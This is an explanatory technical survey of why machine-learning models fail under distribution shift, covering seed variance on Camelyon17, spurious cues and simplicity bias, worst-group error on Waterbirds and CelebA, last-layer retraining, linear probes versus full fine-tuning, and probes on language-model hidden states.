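The most striking variation on a real medical shift is on Camelyon17, a set of about 456,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals that stain and scan their slides differently. The task is to say whether an image contains tumour. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for real shifts, uses a version with training images from three hospitals, images for choosing a model from a fourth, and final test images from a fifth.

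Across ten random seeds, the WILDS baseline network was consistently accurate on new images from the training hospitals, but its accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Some runs did well at every hospital, but results from neither the training hospitals nor the fourth hospital reliably predicted which runs would.

Miller and colleagues tested a wider range of models on Camelyon17, one of the shifts where their linear trend breaks down. They trained random-feature models and various networks designed for ImageNet from scratch with many seeds. These runs produced the spread from about 50% to 95% OOD accuracy among models with 95% ID accuracy. The variation remained large even when they averaged each model over ten training runs, so the type of model and its training settings must matter as well as the seed. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make ID accuracy a better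 predictor of OOD accuracy, but strong random alterations to the training images reduced the variation considerably.

Accuracy after a shift can also depend heavily on which hospital the network is tested on. In one run reported in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network of the same design as the WILDS baseline had 96.6% in-distribution accuracy, but 78.7% at one unseen hospital and 67.3% at the other.

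### One solution for a linear model

Linear regression and logistic regression with a ridge penalty have only one best set of weights for a given dataset. To see why, suppose two different sets of weights, a and b, tied for the lowest value of training error plus penalty. Now take the weights halfway between them. Their training error is at most the average of the other two, because the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. The penalty is strictly smaller than the average, because

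‖(a + b)/2‖² = (‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)/2 − ‖a − b‖²/4

The weights halfway between a and b would therefore beat both, which contradicts the assumption that a and b were the best. So training that runs to completion reaches the same weights from any starting point and with any order of examples. When Jordan repeatedly trained a regularised linear model on CIFAR-10, its accuracy varied by less than 0.01 points. Without a penalty, the solution may not be unique. Beyond the double descent peak, for example, many different sets of weights fit the training data exactly.

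A unique solution removes the effect of the seed, but the weights still depend on the training sample, the features and the strength of the penalty. Correlated features make this dependence stronger. Suppose the outcome is x₁ plus noise, and a second feature, x₂, has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.99 with x₁ in the training population. Both features have variance 1. The table shows the error beyond the noise for three models, before and after a shift that removes the correlation:

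| Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Correlation 0.99 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.02 | 2 |

All three models predict well before the shift. Afterwards, the last model has twice the error of a model that ignores both features and predicts the average, which has an error of 1. A ridge penalty tends to spread weight across correlated features, so its unique solution can be close to the model in the middle row if the penalty is strong enough.

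Training on a new sample has a similar effect. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and two teams each collect 1,000 examples from the training population, then fit ordinary linear regression to both features. Each weight varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 0.22. By the covariate-shift formula of Tripuraneni and colleagues, this variation causes an average error of 0.002 before the shift and 0.1 after it. Rerunning either team's code with a new seed would not reveal this uncertainty.

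D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in genetic data from UK Biobank. They predicted the pressure inside the eye from age, sex, body mass index and genetic variants. Many variants are so highly correlated that researchers sort them into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues used 129 clusters and trained 1,000 linear models with a ridge penalty on 82,309 British volunteers. One model used the variants chosen by standard software, and each of the other 999 used variants picked one at random from each cluster. They then tested the models on 9,662 other British volunteers and 14,898 volunteers whom they classified as non-British from their genetic data.

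The models had similar errors among British volunteers, and the software's choice of variants did slightly better than the random choices. Among non-British volunteers, errors varied far more between models, and the software's choice had no advantage. The rank correlation between the models' errors in the two groups was only 0.135, so testing on British volunteers was almost no help in choosing a model for the other group. Each of the 1,000 models has a unique solution once its variants are chosen, but that choice was largely arbitrary.

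If the features are random, the seed matters again. In a theoretical analysis of random-feature models, D'Amour and colleagues show that two draws of features can give the same in-distribution error but very different predictions. A small shift designed to harm one model can triple its error while hardly affecting the other.

Stable results across seeds are weak evidence that only one model fits the data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) shows this on Camelyon17 by freezing a trained network and retraining only the classifier on top. Ordinary training of the classifier gave almost the same accuracy with every seed. But a method that trains many different classifiers on the same frozen features produced a wider range of OOD accuracy than retraining the whole network with new seeds.

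### Seeds in newer language models

Recent experiments with small language models still show large effects. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the relative positions of cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each one to calculate angles between cities. In each fine-tuning example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The OOD test mixed cities from the two groups.

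The models' final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band, and their median in-distribution (ID) accuracy after fine-tuning was 89%, but their out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 278 models, 216 showed no clear sign of generalising to the mixed groups. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss had OOD accuracy of 30% or more, about as many as a random pick of 27 models would give. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for models on the border between success and failure.

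Yang and Park attribute the differences to the internal map of the cities that each network forms in pretraining. They trained two poor models to match a good model's internal features, and out-of-distribution accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 27% and 28%. Training them to match the good model's outputs instead left it at about 7%. Matching internal features also helped in Pythia language models with 160 and 410 million parameters, which were pretrained on ordinary text. These models are tiny by 2026 standards, and the full set of 278 runs covers only the artificial task.

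For larger language models, the evidence comes mostly from fine-tuning them and testing them on ordinary benchmarks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on standard language tasks and found variances of up to 18.2, a standard deviation of about 4 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance between fine-tuning runs was about twice the variance due to the limited number of test questions. Neither result measures OOD accuracy. As *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes, large models are expensive to fine-tune, so comparisons across several seeds are rare. Repeating their pretraining costs far more. Seed experiments also keep the fine-tuning data fixed, so they can't show how much a small change in that data would alter a large model's behaviour after a shift.

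## Why do models rely on cues that fail elsewhere, and are linear models spared?

A spurious cue, or shortcut, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is later used. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many seemingly unrelated failures of deep networks come from relying on shortcuts. Some image networks fail to recognise a cow on a beach because they learned to detect grass, and some chest X-ray models partly recognise the hospital instead of the disease. The hundred copies of BERT all relied on word overlap to some extent, though the random seed affected how heavily.

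### Different rules, same test score

Geirhos and colleagues, for example, trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched the type of object.

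At least three rules fit the training pictures. A model could tell stars from moons by their shape, by their location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also work on new pictures from the same distribution, so relying on any of them isn't overfitting. Nothing in the training pictures shows that people care about shape.

A linear model on the pixels could use the location shortcut too, just by putting positive weights in the two star corners and negative weights in the two moon corners. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, would avoid this shortcut by design, according to Geirhos and colleagues. So a model's design affects which shortcuts it can use, but a simpler design is not necessarily safer.

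### Training favours the simplest cue

When several cues predict the label, training often settles on the one that is easiest to fit, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it, so a cue that needs one threshold is simpler than one that needs six.

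In one experiment, Shah and colleagues trained networks of six sizes, tuning their training settings, on examples that each had 50 numbers. The first number was a simple but noisy cue, and a single threshold on it gave the right label 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 predicted the label perfectly, but its values fell into seven bands that alternated between the two labels, so separating them took six thresholds.

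The networks' test accuracy was 94.0% to 94.9%, about what they could get from the noisy cue alone. When the researchers shuffled that cue between test examples, accuracy fell to about 50%. Shuffling the 49 perfect cues instead had no effect. When the researchers removed the noisy cue and retrained the networks, accuracy reached 100%, so the networks could have learned the bands.

Simplicity bias therefore reduced accuracy even without a shift. Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the noisy cue alone allows, so the networks must have memorised some of the examples that the cue misclassifies. They overfitted those examples even though a rule with no errors was available.

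The start of training helps to explain this. A network begins with small random weights, and its first updates depend mostly on how much the classes differ on average in each input. This difference is large for a simple cue but zero for a cue whose classes form bands arranged symmetrically around zero, so the network learns little about the bands at first. By the time it could learn them, it may already have removed most of the training loss by using the simple cue. Shah and colleagues prove that, in a network with one hidden layer, the weights on the simple cue become much larger than those on a more complex one.

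Four standard image networks behaved the same way on pictures that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, with 0 always above a car and 1 always above a truck. All four relied entirely on the digit, although one of the designs could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

These datasets are artificial, and it is only a hypothesis that the spurious cues in real data are usually the simple ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations relied on partly synthetic data because "feature" is hard to define in general. They give a more rigorous definition and show that networks with one hidden layer have a simplicity bias.

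A linear model would do no better in the 50-number experiment. It can't separate alternating bands with one threshold, so it too would depend on the noisy cue and fail when that cue stopped working. Simplicity bias makes a deep network behave like a linear model here, even though the network can represent a better rule.

### A linear model with two features

A linear model can also rely on the wrong cue when it is able to use both. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature x₁ is y plus noise with variance 1, and this relationship is the same everywhere. The spurious feature x₂ equals y in 90% of training cases and −y in the rest. The noise in x₁ is unrelated to whether x₂ matches y.

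Least squares chooses weights a and b for the prediction ax₁ + bx₂. With unlimited data, they satisfy

2a + 0.8b = 1

0.8a + b = 0.8

The 2 is the average square of x₁, and 0.8 is the average of x₂y, or 0.9 − 0.1. The solution is a ≈ 0.26 and b ≈ 0.59, so the spurious feature gets more than twice the weight of the core feature. The table shows what happens when x₂ agrees with y less often:

| Model | 90% agreement (training) | 50% agreement | 10% agreement |
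|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on both features | 91% | 56% | 20% |
| Logistic regression on both features | 93% | 72% | 51% |
| Core feature only | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Least squares scores 7 points higher than the core feature in training but 64 points lower in the last column. It does worse than the core feature once agreement falls below about 82%.

Logistic regression loses less accuracy because it weights the two features more evenly, at 2 and about 2.2. These weights give the exact probability of each label in the training population, so no model using only these two features can be more accurate on that population. A deep network that learned the training distribution perfectly would make the same predictions and lose the same 42 points.

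The unstable relationship here is itself linear, so the argument of Lin and colleagues gives the linear model no protection.

### When the core feature is perfect

In that example, the core feature is noisy, so using the spurious one improves training accuracy. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) explains why linear classifiers rely on spurious cues even when the core features predict every label correctly. The researchers trained classifiers to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with an added cue that tended to match the label in training and always contradicted it after the shift. The more often the cue matched in training, the lower the accuracy on the shifted data.

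They identify two causes. The first involves the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that put every training example at least one unit on the correct side of the boundary. Unpenalised logistic regression approaches this classifier if a linear boundary can perfectly separate the classes and training runs long enough.

Suppose the core feature always has the same sign as the label, and the cue is +1 or −1. The smallest magnitude of the core feature is 0.2 among the many examples where the cue agrees with the label, and 1 among the few where it disagrees. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 5 to give every example a margin of at least 1, so its squared weight is 25. Weights of 1.67 on the core feature and 0.67 on the cue also do this, and their squares sum to only 3.2. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the cue. If the cue later reverses, this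 classifier gets every example with a core feature smaller than 0.4 in magnitude wrong, although the sign of the core feature alone would classify them all correctly.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. It arises because a larger group tends to include more hard examples, and fitting these takes larger weights. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority using core features alone, divided by the size needed to fit all the data that way. For a cue of ±1, and under some simplifying conditions, they prove that

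1 − 2√r ≤ weight on the cue ≤ 1/r − 1

At r = 0.01, the weight on the cue is at least 0.8. If the cue reversed, an example with a margin of 1 would fall to −0.6 or lower. At r = 0.95, the weight is at most about 0.05, so the cue hardly matters.

The other cause, called a statistical skew, comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. At first, each training example contributes about equally to the weight updates. If the cue is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label in a share p of examples, the early steps increase its weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.8 when p is 90%. Later steps can undo this, but only very slowly, because the cue's influence relative to the core features shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving that influence requires roughly squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

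To test this effect in networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset in which the cue was unrelated to the label. They then copied the examples where the cue matched the label until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Copies add no new hard examples, so they create no geometric skew. Networks trained on the enlarged dataset still became more vulnerable to changes in the cue. In the simple tasks that the theory covers, linear models trained on data with neither skew do not rely on the cue, but harder tasks can produce other kinds of failure.

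### Larger models and rare groups

A model that relies on a cue can still have high average accuracy if few examples contradict the cue. Researchers therefore group the data by label and cue and report worst-group error, the model's error rate on the group where it does worst.

Waterbirds is a standard dataset for studying reliance on cues that fail elsewhere. It consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, and only 56 show a waterbird on land.

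Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, varied model size on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1% of the images show blond men. During training, the researchers gave rare groups extra weight so that all groups counted equally. These are the worst-group error rates on test images:

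| Dataset | Smaller model | Larger models that fit every training example |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% |

The larger models had lower average error on both datasets, so a developer who looked only at average error would have chosen them. Without the extra weight, models of every size did badly on the rare groups.

The CelebA models were deep networks, but the Waterbirds models were logistic regressions. Sagawa and colleagues passed each image through a fixed pretrained network, used random combinations of its outputs as features, and fitted one weight per feature. The best of these models had 90 features and the largest had 10,000, so a linear model can also do worse on rare groups as it grows.

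Their explanation is that these models tend to fit the data with as little memorisation as possible. Take 1,000 examples from the two-feature problem. A model that follows the spurious feature must memorise the 100 examples where that feature gives the wrong answer, whereas a model that follows the core feature must memorise about 159. A large model therefore tends to use the spurious feature and memorise the exceptions, which doesn't help it with new examples from the rare groups. A small model can't memorise the exceptions, so it can reduce its error on the heavily weighted rare groups only by using the core feature.

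Giving rare examples extra weight stops working once a linear model fits every training example exactly. In the theoretical analysis, logistic regression then approaches the same max-margin classifier with or without the extra weight. Removing examples from the common groups does change the result. If this leaves the spurious feature right only half the time, a model that relies on it must memorise 500 of 1,000 examples, far more than if it relied on the core feature.

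Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the CelebA data. Its worst-group error was 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on the full dataset. The two networks had about the same average error.

Tripuraneni and colleagues' theorem that extra random features never increase error covers only covariate shift. It does not apply to Waterbirds, where how well the background predicts the bird depends on the mix of groups. In Sagawa and colleagues' simulations, larger models did worse on rare groups only when the common groups were large enough and the spurious features informative enough, and they did better when the groups were equal in size.

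### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and tested them on birds against a plain grey background. When the background had matched the bird in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the normal test images but 94% on the grey ones. A network trained with balanced backgrounds scored 94.7% on the grey ones.

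This suggested a cheap remedy. The researchers kept all the trained layers except the last, linear one. They then fitted a new last layer by logistic regression on a small set of held-out examples in which every group was equally common. Average accuracy in the table weights the groups by their share of the training data:

| Task | Spurious cue | Worst-group accuracy, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after |
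|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA hair colour | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic online comments | Mentions of a demographic group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the failure came from the weights in a linear layer, since the features below it already contained the information needed. The same remedy works in the two-feature example. If x₂ agrees with y only half the time in the data used for fitting, least squares gives weights of 0.5 and 0, and accuracy is 84% however often x₂ agrees with y in the test data. In both cases, the remedy lowers accuracy where the cue still works. On Waterbirds, average error in the original mix of groups rose from 1.9% to 5.8%.

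The method requires someone to know what the cue is and to collect examples that contradict it. It also works only with features the network has already learned. When Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with digits and vehicles, they could recover the vehicle information accurately if the digit predicted the correct label in 95% or 99% of the training images, but not if it always did. The Waterbirds networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, which may have supplied some of the bird features, although the method worked on some simpler datasets without pretraining.

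Another test used images in which an object's shape suggests one class and its texture another. An ordinary ImageNet network classified them by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining only the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data. They found that it can improve accuracy for the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

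### Shortcuts in cancer pathology

Researchers have trained deep networks to predict a tumour's mutations from images of the thin tissue slices that pathologists examine under a microscope. This could be faster and cheaper than a genetic test. Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues examined these models in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026, using samples from more than 8,000 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. According to the University of Warwick's announcement of the study, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, many models relied on features that merely occur alongside the mutation.

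For example, mutations in the BRAF gene often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair. A model can predict BRAF mutations fairly well by detecting signs of MSI in the tissue. The researchers checked for such shortcuts by testing the models within subgroups, such as patients with MSI. Accuracy "fell substantially", though the announcement does not include a figure. According to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026), similar drops occurred when the researchers grouped patients by tumour grade or total number of mutations.

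To illustrate the check with invented numbers, suppose 15% of tumours have MSI, and BRAF mutations occur in half of those and in 5% of the others. A model that detects only MSI would have an AUC of about 0.78 for predicting BRAF mutations across all patients. Among patients with MSI, it would give everyone the same score, so its AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing. Its overall AUC would be lower at a hospital where MSI and BRAF mutations occurred together less often.

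A model can perform worse within subgroups without relying on a shortcut. Patients in a subgroup are more alike, which can make prediction harder even for a model that detects real effects of the mutation. Subgroups are also smaller, so their results are less certain.

The researchers compared the networks with a simple predictor, the tumour grade that pathologists already assign based on how abnormal the tissue looks. On some tasks, the networks were right just over 80% of the time, compared with around 75% for grade alone. Grade is easier to collect and understand, but it is just as prone to the subgroup problem. A model based only on grade would predict the same outcome for all patients whose tumours have the same grade.

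## Is a linear layer on a pretrained network more robust than retraining the whole network?

Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network that had already learned a spurious cue. Developers face a similar choice earlier, when they first adapt a pretrained network to their task. They can fit a linear probe or use **full fine-tuning**, which adds a new last layer and updates all the pretrained layers as well.

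Full fine-tuning usually gives higher ID accuracy because the features can adapt to the task. Under a large shift, that adaptation can do harm.

### Ten shifts

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two methods on six training sets and ten shifted test sets, all of images. They tuned both methods on ID data and kept the shifted data for testing. These are the OOD accuracies:

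| Training images | Shifted test images | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt test set | 92.3% | 82.7% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| 30 broad classes, such as fruit | New kinds within each class | 60.7% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 82.4% | 85.1% |
| 17 types of animal | New kinds of each animal | 77.8% | 82.2% |
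| Satellite images, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| ImageNet | Sketches | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| ImageNet | Photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them | 27.8% | 45.7% |
| ImageNet | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| Sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% |

In the animal task, for example, the training images of bears show black bears and sloth bears, and the test images show brown bears and polar bears.

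Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% on ID data and the linear probe 82.9%, but on the shifted data fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and the probe 66.2%. Most of that 7-point difference comes from the last three rows. The probe's median advantage across the ten shifts was 4.5 points. In the last row, the probe was also better on ID data, by 89.4% to 84.5%, perhaps because the training set had only about 20,000 images, so some of its 24-point lead on the shifted data may have little to do with the shift.

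Kumar and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning had simply overfitted. They stopped it at the point that gave the best accuracy on the shifted test data, which no developer could do in practice, and did the same for the probe. Fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and the probe 67.1%, so stopping earlier would have recovered little of the lost accuracy.

### How fine-tuning distorts good features

A network with two inputs and three weights is enough to show the problem. It computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by a last-layer weight v:

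prediction = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Suppose the correct answer is always x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has found the right feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. Only v still has to be learned, and its correct value is 1. In the new training data, however, x₂ is always zero.

A linear probe keeps b₁ and b₂ at 1, finds v = 1 and is right for every input. Full fine-tuning starts v at an arbitrary value, so the first predictions are wrong, and gradient descent corrects them by changing both v and b₁. It never changes b₂, because an input that is always zero has no effect on the training error. With very small steps, b₁² − v² stays constant throughout training, and training stops when v × b₁ = 1. Those two facts determine the result:

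| Starting v | Final v | Final b₁ | Final b₂ | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | x₁ + 0.79x₂ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | x₁ + x₂ |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | x₁ + 1.82x₂ |

All three models make no errors on data like the training data. When x₂ starts to vary, the first model underestimates its effect by a fifth and the third overestimates it by four fifths. Pretraining had balanced the two inputs correctly, but fine-tuning upset that balance by changing the weight on only one of them. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

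Their proof covers the same kind of network with many inputs and features. Fine-tuning changes the features only along directions that occur in the new training data. If the pretrained features are perfect, a linear probe has no OOD error, while fine-tuning from a random last layer has some OOD error throughout training. If the features are slightly wrong, fine-tuning has lower ID error because it can correct them where it has data, but the probe still has much lower OOD error if the features are close enough to perfect.

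In the proof, the fine-tuned model does worse because of how training changes the features. Non-linearity can't be the cause, because the network has two linear layers with no non-linear step between them, so the fine-tuned model and the probe both output a weighted sum of the inputs.

The effect is less clear-cut in real networks. Kumar and colleagues measured how far the features of the animal pictures moved during fine-tuning. The average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. The OOD features moved less, as the theory predicts, but only slightly. In the theory, they would not move at all along directions missing from the training data.

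### When full fine-tuning wins

Under the theory, the probe does better on OOD data only if the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. Kumar and colleagues tested the first condition by repeating the animal task with an older pretrained network that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet. Full fine-tuning then scored 96% on ID data and 71% on OOD data, compared with 92% and 66% for the probe.

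On the two rebuilt test sets in the first table, where the shift is small, the fine-tuned network was more accurate than the probe, by almost 10 points on CIFAR-10.1. On the probit scale, the fine-tuned network's accuracy fell by 0.50 between the old and rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets, and the probe's fell by 0.45. The best network and the random-feature model in Recht and colleagues' study also each fell by 0.45. On this shift, the probe was therefore less accurate than the fine-tuned network and roughly as fragile as the other models.

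That pattern did not hold for the large shifts, where the method with lower ID accuracy generally had higher OOD accuracy. A developer who chose the method with higher ID accuracy would have picked full fine-tuning on five of the six training sets, and would usually have gotten lower OOD accuracy than with the other method.

### Two ways to keep the pretrained features

In the small example, fine-tuning did no harm when v started at its correct value. This suggests training a linear probe first, then fine-tuning the whole network starting from that probe. Kumar and colleagues found that this raised average accuracy to 85.7% on ID data and 68.9% on OOD data, better than either method alone. On the animal pictures, the features moved only about a twentieth as far as in ordinary fine-tuning. The two-step method also had the best accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, at 93.5%. It takes about as much computing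 as fine-tuning alone, because training the probe takes little.

It isn't always the best choice. On the North American satellite images, its in-distribution accuracy was 51.8%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, took a different approach. They fine-tuned CLIP, which can already classify images without further training, and then averaged each weight with its value before fine-tuning:

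new weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after

With α = 0.5, the two sets count equally. These are the results for the largest CLIP model they used:

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Linear layer trained on ImageNet | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| All layers trained on ImageNet | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Linear layer, averaged with the original | 83.7% | 75.9% |
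| All layers, averaged with the original | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Training only the linear layer lowered CLIP's OOD accuracy by less than a point, while training all the layers lowered it by almost 5 points. But the most accurate model in both columns came from training every layer and then averaging, so freezing the lower layers is not the only way to preserve good features.

Both studies tested CLIP models on ImageNet-V2, sketches, renditions and the hard photographs. Across those four test sets, the linear layer beat full fine-tuning by an average of 10 points in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, but by only 4 in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning from CLIP's own classifier, so the last layer was already roughly right. Their larger network may also explain some of the difference.

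Averaging the final weights of two networks that started from different random weights usually produces a network that does no better than guessing. But a fine-tuned network starts from the pretrained one, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high all along the straight line between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights.

For a linear layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores for each class, so the model with the larger lead for its top class tends to determine the prediction. The newly trained layer usually had the larger lead on ImageNet, while the original CLIP classifier had it on most of the shifted test sets, where it was also more accurate on average.

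Averaging also makes the result less sensitive to training settings. Training with two different learning rates (step sizes) gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other but OOD accuracies up to 8 points apart. As with random seeds, ID accuracy did not reveal the difference. After averaging, the higher learning rate no longer involved a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy.

The method needs a pretrained model that can already do the task to some extent, and Wortsman and colleagues tested it only on image classification. The original and fine-tuned weights must also be compatible. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that an equal mix of the two was no longer close to the best choice with a different fine-tuning method, possibly because the new weights had moved too far from the original ones.

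### The last layer may not have the best features

A linear probe normally uses the features just below the network's output, but these aren't always the most useful for new data. In some networks, the final layers map the images of each training class to a tight cluster. This helps with the original classes but discards details that a different task may need. Researchers call these layers a tunnel, and the resulting loss of detail the tunnel effect.

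*What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (Harun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trained 8,604 linear probes across the layers of 64 image networks, some to classify images from the original dataset and others to classify images from new datasets. On the new datasets, in 39 of the networks, a probe just below the output was less than 80% as accurate as a probe on the best layer. The drop in accuracy was below 5% in only four networks.

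The probes for new datasets were trained on labelled images from those datasets, so the experiment shows whether the features are useful for new classes. It doesn't measure how accurate an existing classifier remains under a shift.

The variety of the training images strongly affected the result. With the number of images fixed at 10,000, networks trained on 100 classes had a much weaker tunnel effect than networks trained on ten. Adding more images of the same classes made less difference. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the share of accuracy retained at the last layer from 64% to 78%. Higher image resolution also helped. Extra depth lowered the share, from 89% in an 11-layer network to 69% in a 17-layer one. Harun and colleagues found that having more parameters than training examples played a minor role, although an earlier paper had named it as the main cause.

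They trained most of their networks on 100 ImageNet classes or on CIFAR. They also tested eight widely used networks pretrained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and found no tunnel in most of them and a weak one in two versions of ResNet-50. The last layer may therefore be good enough for a developer who starts from a well-trained public network.

In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) studied shifts within a single task. They first trained linear probes on many images from the shifted distribution. In ResNets, probes on the best earlier layer beat probes on the last layer by 16.8 points on coloured digits, 6.3 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 1.6 points on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. In vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the differences on the same three tests were 1.1, 1.3 and −0.2 points. Non-linear probes gave similar results.

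Using an earlier layer sometimes helped even when the probes were trained only on ID data. Uselis and Oh report a 20% gain in worst-group accuracy on the CelebA celebrity photographs. But they used some images from after the shift to choose the layer, so a developer without such images might not find the right layer.

### Probes on language models

Researchers also train probes on the hidden states of language models, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally for each piece of text. A probe might estimate whether a statement is true or whether the model's answer is likely to be wrong. The language model stays fixed, so researchers choose between a linear probe and a small network.

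On data like the training data, the extra flexibility of a non-linear probe often adds little. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) tested probes that identify a word's dictionary form and its grammatical ending, and scored them by selectivity, which discounts accuracy gained by memorising. In English, Chinese, German, French and Russian, non-linear probes generally scored no higher than linear ones and often scored lower, but in Turkish they scored higher in several families of models.

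Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to separate different kinds of shift. They took 500 medical exam questions, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical shorthand and casual internet language. They then trained linear probes on the hidden states of four small language models to tell right answers from wrong ones. These are the average losses of AUC:

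| What changed | Loss of AUC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Questions from the medical part of MMLU, a general knowledge test | 0.12 |
| Questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

The probes performed well on a new topic but poorly on one of the new question sets. Mishra and colleagues rewrote some of the MedMCQA questions in the format of the training questions and found that the difference in format did not account for the drop in performance. They conclude that the probes rely partly on the structure of the dataset they were trained on. The figure for writing style may slightly overstate the probes' robustness, because for each style they reported the result from the layer that did best on the test questions. For the new question sets, they fixed the layer in advance.

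A non-linear probe with 128 hidden units gave no meaningful improvement. A simpler linear probe, which uses only the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers, did as well as logistic regression.

Larger shifts do more damage. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a language model's answers are. Their score measures how well a probe ranks the answers. Picture someone throwing out the most doubtful answers first and checking how good the remaining ones are. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0. The table gives averages over two language models and three question-answering datasets, with all probes on a middle layer:

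| Probe | No shift | New dataset | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Linear, trained by gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
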